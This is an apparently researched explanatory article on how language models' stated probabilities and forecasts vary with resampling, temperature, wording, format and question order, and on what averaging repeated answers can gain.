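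A vote can be much more accurate than the individual answers. Suppose a question has two possible answers and each independent sample is right 60% of the time. The chance that at least 6 of 11 samples are right is

Σ C(11, j) × 0.6^j × 0.4^(11−j), summed from j = 6 to 11, which is about 0.75.

If each sample is right only 40% of the time, the vote makes things worse.

| Samples | Majority right if each sample is right 60% of the time | Majority right if each sample is right 40% of the time |
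|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

A model's overall accuracy therefore doesn't show whether voting will help. For example, a model might be right 80% of the time on half of a test's questions and 40% of the time on the other half. A single sample would score 60% on average. With a very large number of votes, the model would get the first half right and the second half wrong, scoring 50%.

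Voting suits arithmetic problems because there are many ways to be wrong. If 40% of samples give the right answer and the rest are split evenly among six wrong ones, each wrong answer gets only 10% of the votes, and the right answer will almost always win with enough samples. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so every wrong sample votes for it.

Averaging probabilities works differently from voting on answers. Suppose a model's stated probabilities for an event average 60% and mostly fall between 55% and 65%. If each answer counts as a vote for the outcome it makes more likely, Yes will win nearly every time, while the mean will get closer to 60% as more answers are added. If the event really has a 60% chance, then 60% is the right forecast, and a hundred votes for Yes are no reason to raise it. The large gains from voting on arithmetic are therefore weak evidence of how much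 averaging will improve a forecast. But averaging is safer than voting, because it improves the expected Brier score even on questions that a model usually gets wrong.

Numerical estimates are a closer comparison. For *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) collected 2.51 million answers from 15 open models to 529 questions about quantities that can only be estimated. They averaged the answers on a logarithmic scale, as in the casino study. Averaging thirty answers from one model reduced its error by a median of 1.7%, and by 5.4% at most. If the answers had been centered on the truth, the reduction would have been 74% to 79%. Most of the error was shared, and all 15 models tended to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones.

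These were fairly small models with their reasoning modes switched off. Most answers came at a low temperature of 0.4, but raising it to 1.0 changed the averaged error by only about 1%. Averaging may help stronger models even less. Fortuna and Bertalanič cite a 2025 study by Chuang and colleagues in which taking the median of 30 chains of reasoning helped weak models a lot but didn't help the strongest ones.

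Across questions, the errors of two answers had a correlation of 0.91 if they came from the same model and 0.59 if they came from different models. In roughly Vul and Pashler's terms, if the models were equally accurate, unlimited answers from one model would be worth about as much as single answers from 1.3 different models. The comparable figure for people in the casino data was about 1.5.

### How far a fresh call resembles a second guess

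A model doesn't remember its answer from a separate call unless the user supplies it, so a fresh call is like a second guess from someone who has completely forgotten the first. Forgetting seems to be part of why a delay helps people, since van Dolder and van den Assem cite a finding that people with weaker working memory gain more from averaging their own guesses. In Fortuna and Bertalanič's data, the errors that remained after removing the shared error were almost completely uncorrelated. Resamples also have the advantage that none is worse on average than another, whereas people's second guesses were worse than their first in both crowd-within experiments.

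The analogy between people and models doesn't extend to the delay between guesses. Over three weeks, a person reads, talks to people and comes to see a question differently, so part of what looked like a lasting bias on the first day may have gone. A model's weights stay the same between calls, so asking the same version the same question three weeks later is no better than asking a minute later, unless the model can search for new evidence. The 1.32 figure is therefore a poor guide to the value of a second call.

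Asking a model again in the same conversation is more like Vul and Pashler's immediate condition, because the model can see its first answer. The same is true of asking for several estimates in one reply. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) describes such estimates as interdependent. Herzog and Hertwig's instruction to assume the first guess was wrong corresponds to changing the prompt, not to resampling.

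People who have practised a task may be a better comparison for a capable model. Fiechter and Kornell (2021), in *How the wisdom of crowds, and of the crowd within, are affected*, briefly showed people between 50 and 100 asterisks and asked how many there were. Averaging their own answers made untrained people more accurate. After 12 practice rounds with feedback, people were much more accurate but gave almost the same answer each time. Averaging their own answers no longer helped, though averaging answers from different people still did.

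## How far the number moves when the same question is repeated

When a user asks a current model exactly the same question again, the stated probability usually changes by a few percentage points. On some questions it changes much more, and researchers' summary figures can hide these larger changes.

### Six answers about each cancer trial

Fezzi (2026), in *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*, asked GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 5.5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Gemini 3.6 Flash how likely particular Phase 3 cancer trials were to run to completion instead of stopping early. Each prompt described a trial's design and asked for a whole number from 0 to 100. For 150 of the trials, Fezzi sent each model the identical prompt six times. The median spread among a model's six answers to the same question was between 1.8 and 2.2 points for every model.

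DeepSeek behaved very differently from the other three models, although those medians make all four look equally steady. It gave the same answer all six times on 43% of the trials, so its median comes from a trial where the answer barely moved. On another 21% of the trials, its answers jumped between 0 and 100. Five answers of 100 and one of 0 have a standard deviation of 37 points, and three of each have a standard deviation of 50. Someone who asked once about such a trial might have got 100, meaning it was certain to finish, when the next call would have given 0.

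The median spread is also the wrong figure for judging what averaging could achieve, because the gain depends on the mean of the squared spreads, which the largest spreads dominate. If a model's spread were 2 points on every question, averaging could improve its Brier score by at most 0.02² = 0.0004. DeepSeek has the same median spread, but if its answers on the unstable trials were all either 0 or 100, averaging six of them would improve its score by at least 0.21 × 0.37² = 0.029 over a typical single run, about 70 times as much.

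The jumps also affected how well DeepSeek appeared to rank the trials. Fezzi measured ranking by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen completed trial gets a higher forecast than a randomly chosen stopped one. Across the six runs, Claude's AUC stayed between 0.928 and 0.945, while DeepSeek's ranged from 0.723 to 0.798. Fezzi had collected another full set of answers a few days earlier, with slightly different prompts and through an intermediary service. In that earlier set, DeepSeek ranked the trials with the newest results better when the prompt left out the number of patients enrolled (0.710 against 0.686). In the later set, it ranked them much worse without that number (0.682 against 0.781). Fezzi concludes that the earlier result was probably noise.

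Some unstable trials may have looked stable even across six runs. If a model gives a stray answer one time in six, six runs all agree about a third of the time, and three runs all agree 58% of the time. Agreement across two or three runs is therefore poor evidence that an answer is stable.

The audit may also understate how much forecasts vary when the models don't already know the outcome, because an answer recalled from memory may well be steadier than one a model has to work out. Given only a trial's design, the models could give the exact registry number for between 43% and 69% of all the trials in the audit, and they often recalled the outcome.

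### Why a 96% share says little about one forecast

In *CFOs Meet LLMs*, Graham, Harvey and Jha (2026) made many more repeated calls, but they asked for ratings instead of probabilities. They had GPT-5.4 play the chief financial officer (CFO) of a particular company on a past date and rate its optimism about the US economy from 0 to 100. They wrote a prompt to match each of 6,075 real survey responses and sent each prompt three times, with web search switched on. The spread among the three ratings averaged 2.2 points. Differences between repeated calls accounted for about 4% of the variance in the ratings, and differences between survey responses accounted for the rest.

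Statisticians call this share the intraclass correlation. If B is the variance of the average answer from one prompt to another, and W is the variance between calls with the same prompt, then

share between prompts = B / (B + W)

The three-call averages had a standard deviation of 16.2 points across prompts. Together with the 96% share, that implies a W of about 11 square points, or a typical (root-mean-square) spread of 3.4 points. This is larger than the mean spread of 2.2 points, partly because three calls tend to understate the spread and probably also because some prompts varied much more than others.

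B measures how different the questions are from each other, not how reliable any one answer is. Suppose W stays the same but the companies and dates are more alike, so that the average answers have a standard deviation of only 4 points. The share then drops to 16/(16 + 11.4), or 58%, although each answer is as repeatable as before. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) reports results for three models that answered two survey questions ten times each on behalf of 340 respondents. The share for GPT-5.4-mini was 60% on one question and 77% on the other, while for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash it was 97% or 98% on both.

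The share also doesn't measure accuracy. A model that answered 90% to every question beginning with a vowel and 10% to all others would have a share of 100%. In Graham and colleagues' study, the model's scores explained only 27% of the variance in the real CFOs' answers. Even after the best straight-line adjustment, the typical error was about 15 points, compared with a standard deviation of 17.6 points in the CFOs' answers. So a second call would usually be within a few points of the first, but both could easily be 15 points from the real CFO's answer.

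The prompts probably made the scores steadier too. Where possible, they included the person's earlier survey answers and the model's earlier scores for that person, along with a statement that continuity mattered. A model shown earlier scores of 55, 58 and 60 is unlikely to answer 40. A user who asks about a new event usually provides no earlier answers or scores like these.

### Agents that search for evidence

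Murphy measured the effect of giving a forecasting agent a written belief state, a short structured summary containing its current probability, the main evidence on each side and the questions still open. The agent rewrote this summary after every search. A comparison agent kept its full search history but had no such summary. Each agent ran five times on every question.

On market questions, the belief state reduced Gemini 3.1 Pro's mean spread from 9.4 points to 3.0, and Gemini 3 Flash's from 10.5 to 3.2. GPT-5.4's spread rose slightly. Murphy doesn't know why the models differ. Failed runs may contribute to the difference, and to the fall in the Gemini models' spread, because a failed run without a belief state counted as 50%, while an agent with one could fall back on its latest estimate. Murphy left Kimi K2.5 out of the comparison because it failed so often without the belief state.

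Gemini 3.1 Pro also became more accurate on these questions, and the Brier score of its five-run average fell from about 0.045 to 0.025. If every question had the mean spread, the smaller spread between runs would explain only (0.094² − 0.030²)/5 = 0.0016 of that improvement. The figure would be higher if the spread varied between questions, but most of the improvement probably came from a drop in the error common to all five runs. Murphy suggests that the summary may have helped the agent write better search queries.

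All of these agents could see the current market price, which presumably kept their forecasts closer together. Runs can still diverge widely, as in one of Murphy's examples, which asked whether the website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 1, 2025. President Trump had ordered the renaming of the Gulf of Mexico that January. Five runs of Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 57%, with a standard deviation of 20 points. One run ended at 28%, so the other four averaged 64%. The site did not make the change in time.

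The path of that one sceptical run is instructive:

| Step | Probability | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | The agent had no evidence yet |
| 1 | 5% | A first search suggested that attempts to rename places usually fail |
| 2 | 65% | The agent found the order and learned that Google Maps had changed its label |
| 3 to 9 | 65% | Further searches settled nothing, though one indicated that WorldAtlas uses fixed map images |
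| 10 | 28% | The agent concluded that such sites take one to three years to update |

The final drop of 37 points came without any new search result. The agent had already seen signs that the maps were fixed images, but it concluded this only when it wrote its final answer. Giving every run the same evidence would therefore not have removed this source of variation. The other four runs never concluded that the maps were fixed images.

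The sceptical run scored 0.08, while the average forecast scored 0.32. The runs' scores averaged about 0.36, so the average forecast did better than a run picked at random would have on average. Nobody could have known before July that the sceptical run was the one to trust. The 20-point spread did at least show that the runs differed on something important, and a user who read the five explanations could have checked how WorldAtlas makes its maps.

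*From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (Cao, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that, where possible, first calculates a base probability with a quantitative model, such as a standard model of share prices. It then multiplies the odds by a factor for each relevant development that the model leaves out. If the base probability is 20% and the agent chooses a factor of 1.5 in one run and 1.3 in another, its forecasts are 27% and 25%. Across five full runs on 50 Polymarket questions, the mean spread was 4.1 percentage points with GPT-5.4 and 3.9 with GPT-5.4-mini. Between 94% and 96% of the questions had a spread below 10 points.

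Different search results can greatly affect a model's forecasts. *ForecastGym* (Tao, Li and Fan, 2026) recorded what four commercial search services returned for 150 open questions from prediction markets, and later had models forecast from the stored results. The services received the same initial queries but returned largely different pages. Changing the service altered a model's Brier score by up to 0.043, more than the difference between the best and worst models. Repeated runs with a single service probably differ less, but measuring an agent's spread with one service doesn't show how its forecasts would change with another.

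### More variation in the middle of the scale

An older experiment suggests that the spread of a model's estimates depends on the probability being estimated. For *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (2024), Zhu and Griffiths asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two sizes of Llama 2 about events such as rain on a random day in England in 2025. They sent each prompt five times at a temperature of 1 and told the models to reply with only a number. Answers varied most when they averaged around 50% and least when they averaged close to 0% or 100%. People's repeated judgments follow the same pattern. Larger models varied less than smaller ones.

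Zhu and Griffiths explain the pattern with a theory of human judgment called the Bayesian Sampler. A person imagines N cases, counts how many include the event, and then moves the result toward 50% to allow for the small sample. If θ is the underlying probability and β is the strength of the pull toward 50%, then

average answer = (Nθ + β) / (N + 2β)

variance = Nθ(1 − θ) / (N + 2β)²

With N = 10 and β = 1, the formulas give:

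| Underlying probability | Average answer | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 13 points |
| 90% | 83% | 8 points |
| 99% | 91% | 3 points |

The theory explains larger models' steadier answers by a larger N, which reduces the spread. In this theory, the pull toward 50% is shared error.

The upside-down U is only weak evidence for this mechanism, because a scale from 0 to 1 tends to produce that shape anyway. Answers that average m can't have a variance above m(1 − m), so answers that average 2% can't vary much. Random noise of constant size in log-odds would also make answers vary more in the middle of the scale. Zhu and Griffiths say that their data don't distinguish the Bayesian Sampler from a rival theory in which the imagined cases are misread at random.

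There seems to be no direct test of the relation on current models. Fezzi's results for DeepSeek look like an extreme case of it. The variance is zero when all six answers in a trial are 100, and as large as the trial's average allows when the answers are a mixture of 0 and 100. This corresponds to N = 1 and β = 0 in the formulas above, as if each answer were the outcome of a single simulated case.

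Researchers have also tested whether newer models' probabilities for different events are consistent with each other. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* cites a 2026 experiment by Imannezhad and colleagues in which 18.8% of GPT-5's judgments broke a rule of probability, compared with 58.5% of people's. One such error is giving "windy and wet" a higher probability than "wet". This result is encouraging, but it doesn't show how much GPT-5's answer varies when the same question is repeated.

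### Round numbers

Models rarely use the whole scale. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) had six models answer quiz questions and state their confidence from 0 to 100. Between 89% and 97% of the stated confidences were multiples of 5, and no model used more than 28 of the 101 possible values. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered exactly 100 on 68% of the questions and was right on only 79% of those. The main experiment used a temperature of 0. When Dai and Wang repeated one quiz at a temperature of 1, GPT-5.2 still gave a multiple of 5 on 88% of the questions. Models may use more of the scale when they forecast events, but their preference for round numbers is probably similar.

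Rounding can hide variation or exaggerate it. Suppose a model rounds its answers to the nearest multiple of 5. If it would otherwise answer 21%, give or take a point, every answer comes out as 20%, and the measured spread is zero. With the same noise around 22.5%, about half of the answers come out as 20% and half as 25%, and the measured spread is 2.5 points.

If a model answers 80% five times and 85% once, the spread is 1.9 points. This is close to the median in Fezzi's audit, so on a typical trial a model may have switched only once to a neighbouring round number, though several moves of one or two points would give the same figure.

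Averaging can recover some of the precision lost to rounding, but only when the answers vary. If half of them are 20% and half are 25%, the average is 22.5%, which is not one of the model's answers. If all of them are 20%, the average is also 20%, and the rounding becomes part of the shared error. The loss of accuracy is usually tiny. Rounding to the nearest 5 percentage points moves a probability by at most 2.5 points, which adds at most about 0.0006 to the expected Brier score of an otherwise correct forecast. Rounding matters more for rare events, where a user may care a great deal about the difference between 2% and 0.1%. If a model always rounds both to 0%, averaging more answers can't help the user tell them apart.

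### Temperature and reasoning

Temperature affects a model's wording much more than its numbers. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) compared repeated outputs from two older small models. About 24% of GPT-4o-mini's outputs were distinct at a temperature of 0, and almost every run produced a new text at 0.7. In *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026), a model rated people's abilities on a numerical scale at temperatures from 0 to 2, with 20 samples at each setting. The ratings stayed highly stable across temperatures, and in some conditions at a temperature of 1 they were all identical.

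The temperature formula explains how this can happen. At a temperature of 1, if the top answer scores 8 higher than the next one, the model gives the second answer about once for every 3,000 times it gives the first. Doubling the temperature halves the effective gap, so the ratio becomes about 1 to 55, and the second answer would still be easy to miss in 20 samples. In the Greenland example, where the top two scores were only 1.15 apart, the same doubling raised the spread from 5.8 points to 9.3.

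That calculation applies to a model that writes its number immediately, and temperature may have a larger effect on one that reasons first. Fezzi ran Gemini at a temperature of 0, and its median spread was still about 2 points, similar to Claude's and GPT-5.5's at their default settings. Users often can't control the temperature. Claude's interface did not accept a temperature setting, and DeepSeek's reasoning mode may ignore it.

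It is still unclear whether longer reasoning makes a forecast steadier, because none of these studies varied the amount of reasoning within the same model. In Fezzi's audit, DeepSeek produced by far the most text, about 4,600 tokens per call including its reasoning, and was the least stable. GPT-5.5 produced about 1,000 tokens, Gemini about 800 and Claude about 230, yet these three models had almost the same median spread. Other differences between the models could also have affected their stability.

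Longer reasoning could make forecasts vary either less or more between runs. It gives a model more chances to notice a consideration such as WorldAtlas's fixed maps, and if every run noticed it, the forecasts would agree more. But it also gives two runs more chances to diverge. If a model reasons its way to complete certainty, as DeepSeek often seems to, a small difference in the argument can change the answer by 100 points.

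### The measurements side by side

| Study | Model | Task | Repeats | Measure | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fezzi | Four models | Completion of cancer trials, no search | 6 | Median spread | 1.8 to 2.2 points |
| Fezzi | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Same | 6 | Trials with jumps between 0 and 100 | 21% |
| Graham and colleagues | GPT-5.4 | Optimism ratings, with search | 3 | Mean spread | 2.2 points |
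| Cao and colleagues | GPT-5.4 | Polymarket questions, with search | 5 | Mean spread | 4.1 points |
| Cao and colleagues | GPT-5.4-mini | Same | 5 | Mean spread | 3.9 points |
| Murphy | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Market questions, with search | 5 | Mean spread without and with a belief state | 9.4 and 3.0 points |
| Murphy | Gemini 3 Flash | Same | 5 | Same | 10.5 and 3.2 points |
| Murphy | Gemini 3.1 Pro | The WorldAtlas question | 5 | Spread on one question | 20 points |

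Ranking the models by the last column would be a mistake. A few very unstable questions raise a mean but not a median, so DeepSeek's mean spread must be several times its median. Murphy chose the WorldAtlas question as an illustration, so it is weak evidence of how often runs diverge that far.

The measured spread also depends on the mix of questions. If spread is largest in the middle of the scale, a set of questions with near-certain answers will make any model look steady. Prompts that supply a market price or a person's earlier answers will do the same. The optimism ratings aren't probabilities, so a move from 55 to 60 on that scale can't be assessed with a Brier score.

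The measured spread also depends on the number of repeats. If answers follow a bell curve, the usual standard deviation is on average 11% too low with three answers and 5% too low with six. Dividing by the number of answers, instead of by one less, increases the shortfall to 28% and 13%. A small number of repeats is even more misleading when answers are usually the same but occasionally jump, because most sets of three will contain no jump and a few will contain a very large one.

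## How far the number moves when wording, format or order changes

Suppose a model's answers to a question have a spread of 4 percentage points when the same wording is repeated. If a user words the question five ways and asks each version once, the answers will differ by about 4 points even if the wording has no effect. To show that wording matters, an experimenter has to ask each version several times and check that the averages differ by more than chance would produce.

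*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) shows how to do this for yes-or-no verdicts, using 100 trials of each wording. If a model says Yes with probability p, chance alone gives its Yes rate over n trials a variance of p(1 − p)/n, so

wording variance = observed variance of the rates − p(1 − p)/n

If a model answers Yes half the time, chance alone gives its Yes rate over 100 samples a standard deviation of 5 points. So if the Yes rates for five wordings have a standard deviation of 6 points, the standard deviation due to wording is only about √(36 − 25) = 3.3 points. For stated probabilities, the variance to subtract is s²/K, where s is the standard deviation between resamples of the same wording and K is the number of resamples per wording.

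The versions of a prompt must also mean the same thing. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) requires them to share the same task, inserted material, answer format, level of reasoning and scoring method. Some of the largest published "prompt effects" come from experiments that change one of these.

### Wording

Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, described two businesses to a model and asked which was more likely to succeed, A or B. They phrased the question five ways, sent each version 20 times and recorded the probability the model gave the token "A". The version with rearranged clauses gave probabilities 8 to 28 points away from the others. Turning verbs into nouns moved the probability 16.5 points from the original. Swapping in synonyms moved it 3.2 points,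 a shift that could easily be chance.

Over 100 repeats of an identical prompt, the token probability of "A" ranged from 0.68 to 0.92. Camuffo and colleagues attribute this to rounding in the hardware, although the range is far wider than the shifts of up to 5% that Fu and colleagues measured. The larger wording effects are still clear when each version of the prompt is averaged over 20 calls. But they come from a single pair of businesses, so they don't show how much wording matters on a typical question.

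The same paper reports shifts of up to 85 points, but those come from changing the question. When the model was asked to answer as an environmental activist, its probability differed by 69 points from its answer as an investor and by 85 points from its answer as a founder. Asking which description was better written, instead of which business would succeed, moved the probability about 13 points. Naming Peter Thiel or Elon Musk as a backer of one of the businesses, instead of an unknown person, also moved it about 13 points, though a famous investor's support might be real evidence of success.

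A small change in wording should sometimes change the answer. Hearsay, for example, is weaker evidence than a known fact, so it should move a model's estimate less. In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang (2026) gave models an everyday situation and a new piece of information, then asked how likely some statement was. When the prompt presented the information as something "you learned", the stated probability moved 16 to 29 points in the expected direction, depending on the model and how Jhang ran it. When the prompt began "Someone said that", the probability moved 2 to 9 points less in 13 of the 15 configurations.

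Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, found that stated confidence barely changes with mild rewording. They kept each factual question fixed and varied the instruction around it in ten ways, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question". Across 11 models, the latest from 2025, the standard deviation of stated confidence averaged about 1 point on a set of science questions and 2 points on PopQA, whose questions are often about obscure people and things. The models always took their top-scoring token, so sampling noise contributed little to this variation. However, the comparison included only wordings that produced equivalent answers.

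This steadiness was not a sign of good judgment, because stated confidence also hardly changed when a model gave an answer with a different meaning. The average difference in confidence between two answers was only 3 to 7 points larger when their meanings differed than when they meant the same thing. On PopQA, stated confidence had a Brier score of 0.59, much worse than the 0.25 for always saying 50%.

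Rewording can have almost no effect on current models' estimates when the task is a well-defined calculation. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 combined several reports into a probability. Replacing an exact copy of an earlier report with a new report moved the log-odds by 0.51 in the paper's units, which matches the exact calculation, while replacing the copy with a paraphrase of the same earlier report moved them by 0.0006. These are averages over 240 cases, so shifts in opposite directions could cancel, but an average this close to the exact answer gives little reason to expect large shifts.

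Cao and colleagues noticed that their forecasting agent also described the same consideration differently from run to run. For example, it used "strike magnet" in one run and "pinning" in another for a share price's tendency to settle at $320. It multiplied the odds by largely consistent factors despite the different wording.

### Wording compared with resampling

Some experiments measured both kinds of variation, so their results give a ratio of wording variance to resampling variance. Two answers to the same prompt have an expected squared difference of 2s². Two answers to different wordings have an expected squared difference of 2s² + 2w². For yes-or-no answers, the squared difference is 1 when they disagree and 0 when they agree, so disagreement rates are enough:

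w²/s² = (disagreement across wordings − disagreement within a wording) / disagreement within a wording

*Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) tested whether models' advice changes when the same risk is described as a gain or a loss, such as 80% of patients surviving or 20% dying. Repeated answers to the same description disagreed 7.1% of the time, and answers to opposite descriptions disagreed 34.3% of the time. Switching the description therefore added 27.2 percentage points of disagreement, 3.8 times the amount between repeated answers. Psychologists have long known that this contrast sways people, so neutral paraphrases would probably have a smaller effect.

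Camuffo and colleagues' test of five phrasings gave F = 32.3, which implies that the variance between phrasings was 1.6 times the variance among repeated calls. F is 20 times the variance of the five averages, divided by the variance among repeated calls. Subtracting 1 removes the part due to chance, and dividing by 20 gives the ratio.

*Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) reports that prompts explained 36% of the variance in how original the models' ideas were, while resampling explained 11%. For the number of ideas, prompts explained 4% and resampling 34%. The prompts may differ in meaning as well as wording, since they are partly ways of steering the model.

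| Study | What changed | What was measured | Wording variance ÷ resampling variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* | Gains or losses | Advice | 3.8 |
| *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* | Creative prompts | Originality | 3.4 |
| Camuffo and colleagues | Five phrasings | Token probability | 1.6 |
| *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* | Creative prompts | Number of ideas | 0.1 |

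*Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) is consistent with the higher ratios. At temperature zero, the correctness of the answer changed between repeated runs of the same wording in 0.2% to 4.9% of cases, and between different wordings in up to 16.4%. These ranges cover several models and tests, so they don't give a single ratio.

Other designs overstate the effect of wording. *Brittlebench* (2026) splits the variance in test scores into question difficulty, prompt sensitivity and run-to-run noise, but warns that its prompt component is an upper bound because it can include sampling noise. In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) sent 12 models survey questions about values, using ten random seeds for one prompt and then 30 different prompts. Those prompts varied in tone as well as wording, with some friendly and others combative. The measured noise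 for the commercial models was also a lower bound, so dividing the spread across prompts by it would greatly overstate the effect of wording. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the experiment's setup made the measured noise zero on every question.

None of the ratios in the table comes from stated probabilities of future events. If the ratio for forecasts is 1.6, averaging one call from each of twelve equivalent wordings gives about an eighth of the variance of averaging twelve calls with one wording. If the ratio is 0.1, it still gives only about half the variance. The made-up example in the theory section used a ratio of 4, slightly above the highest one measured here.

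### Answer format

Asking for confidence in a different format can change which answers a model seems most sure of. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, put 3,000 questions to each of five small Qwen2.5 models and elicited confidence in three ways:

- a whole number from 0 to 100
- one of five labels, from "certain" to "no idea"
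- a choice between answering and passing, with 1 point for a right answer, −2 for a wrong one and 0 for a pass

Under a criterion set in advance, the formats would count as measuring the same thing if every pair had a rank correlation of at least 0.60. The correlation was 0.126 between numbers and labels, −0.069 between numbers and the choice to answer, and 0.247 between labels and the choice to answer.

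The correlations were weak partly because about 87% of the numbers were 90 or higher, so their ranking depended mostly on small differences near the top of the scale. Even a consistent model would show a weak correlation if nearly all its estimates were close to certainty. Random variation between calls would lower the correlations further.

Under the scoring rule, a model that is right with probability p gains p − 2(1 − p) = 3p − 2 points on average by answering, so it should answer whenever p is above two thirds. At 90%, answering gains 0.7 points on average. Yet the models passed 27% of the time when they had stated 90% or more, so in those cases their stated probabilities and their decisions can't both reflect the same belief.

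These models have at most 7 billion parameters, and stronger ones may do better. Camuffo and colleagues asked three OpenAI models whether one business was better than another, as a yes-or-no question, on a five-point scale and as a probability. GPT-4o-mini almost always answered No to the yes-or-no question but leaned toward Yes in the other two formats. The reasoning model o4-mini was much more consistent.

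Asking for several estimates in one reply also shifts the answer. Jhang compared a single probability with the weighted average of five probabilities that a model wrote together. In all 15 configurations, the five-estimate format reduced the share of extreme answers (5% or less, or 95% or more), by between 6.5 and 39 percentage points. In most configurations, it also reduced how far the probabilities moved in response to new information, by up to 13.7 points. The questions were about everyday situations whose right probabilities nobody knows, so the experiment can't show which format is more accurate.

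### Order

Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, told models that a man and a woman worked at a hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse. Each model gave the probability that the man was the doctor, then updated it after being told that one of the two had recently performed surgery. It also estimated how many doctors and how many nurses perform surgery, before or after the other two estimates.

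When Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave those percentages first, it put the probability that the surgeon was the doctor at exactly 100% in all 210 sessions. When it gave them last, its median answer was 95%. Chance can't explain the difference, given so many sessions and no variation in one order. GPT-4o also showed a large order effect, and people showed a smaller one.

In nearly every session, the models said that 0% of nurses perform surgery. If that is true, Bayes' rule implies that the person who operated must be the doctor, whatever the starting probability. Starting from 67%, an answer of 95% would be right only if nurses performed surgery about a tenth as often as doctors. When Claude had already written "0%" in the conversation, its later answer followed from that figure, and when it had not, its answer was less certain. Changing the order therefore also changed the text in the model's context,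 which may explain the different answers.

Question order also changes people's answers to surveys. In a 1997 Gallup poll, 50% of respondents called Bill Clinton honest when asked about him first, but 57% did after a question about Al Gore. The share who called Gore honest fell from 68% when he came first to 60% when he came second. But the share who called only one of the two men honest was almost the same in both orders, at 22.1% and 22.5%. This pattern, called the QQ equality, holds approximately in many surveys.

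Kang (2026), in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, tested the equality on one open model with 4 billion parameters. Kang read the token probabilities of the two possible answers directly, so sampling noise did not affect the results. The equality failed for 13 of 18 pairs of questions. Some order effects were almost total. In one pair, the probability of answering Yes to a question was 99 percentage points higher when that question came second than when it came first.

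For 17 of the 18 pairs, most of the token probabilities were above 99% or below 1%, so the model usually behaved like a single respondent with a fixed answer, and it would be a mistake to treat these changes as shifts in a population's opinion. For 4 of the 13 pairs with answers labelled "A" and "B", swapping the labels changed whether the regularity held. For one of them, the order effects on the two questions added up to 146 points with one labelling and 3 with the other.

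Order can matter even within a single question. In *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026), a model's probabilities stayed largely stable under ordinary paraphrasing but were clearly less stable when the evidence came before the definitions of the possible states. Asking each question in a separate call avoids order effects between questions, but the user still has to choose or vary the order of the material within each prompt.

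### A moved forecast is not always a better one

Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, tested 38 prompts on 100 forecasting questions with four models from 2024. The control prompt asked only for a probability, while the others added instructions, such as to start from how often similar events happen, reason step by step or use Bayes' rule. Most of the prompts changed how the model was told to reason, so the study is not a test of paraphrasing.

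Forecasts were on average 13.4 points away from 50% with the control prompt and 19.9 points away with the Bayesian prompt, so they must have moved by at least 6.5 points on average. Accuracy changed much less. Only two prompts had statistically significant effects on it, and both made forecasts worse. The Bayesian prompt raised the Brier score by 0.030, and a prompt that asked the model to propose several forecasts, evaluate them and select one raised it by 0.033.

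Some algebra separates the two effects. Let d be the distance of a forecast from 50%, on a scale from 0 to 1. Then

Brier score = 0.25 + average of d² − average lean toward the truth

where the lean is +d for a forecast on the right side of 50% and −d for one on the wrong side. A forecast of 80% for an event that happens scores 0.25 + 0.09 − 0.30 = 0.04. Moving away from 50% always raises the d² term, so it pays only if the forecasts lean the right way often enough. The means and standard deviations in the paper give the approximate change in each term, compared with the control prompt:

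| Prompt | Average distance from 50% | Change in average d² | Change in Brier score | Implied change in lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian reasoning | 19.9 points | +0.027 | +0.030 | −0.003 |
| Propose, evaluate, select | 17.5 points | +0.015 | +0.033 | −0.018 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 17.2 points | +0.017 | −0.011 | +0.028 |
| Frequency of similar events | 15.2 points | +0.010 | −0.014 | +0.024 |

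The Bayesian prompt moved forecasts further from 50% without making them better informed, and this shift accounts for nearly all of its harm to accuracy. Step-by-step reasoning and the propose-evaluate-select prompt moved forecasts about equally far from 50%, but accuracy improved with the first and fell with the second. The improvements from step-by-step reasoning and from thinking about frequencies may be due to chance, since neither was significant after Schoenegger and colleagues corrected for testing so many prompts.

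Each prompt ran only once per question and model, so a change in any single forecast may be due to chance, even at temperature zero. The averages are more reliable because each covers nearly 400 forecasts.

### Checking forecasts against each other

If a model's estimate changes when a question is reworded, the change can reveal an error before anyone knows the outcome. Suppose a model gives a 50% chance that Greenland will announce a referendum date by some deadline and, in a separate call, a 60% chance that it won't. Exactly one of these will happen, so the probabilities should add up to 100%. Someone who sold a bet paying $1 on each outcome, for 50 and 60 cents, would collect $1.10 and pay out $1, making 10 cents either way.

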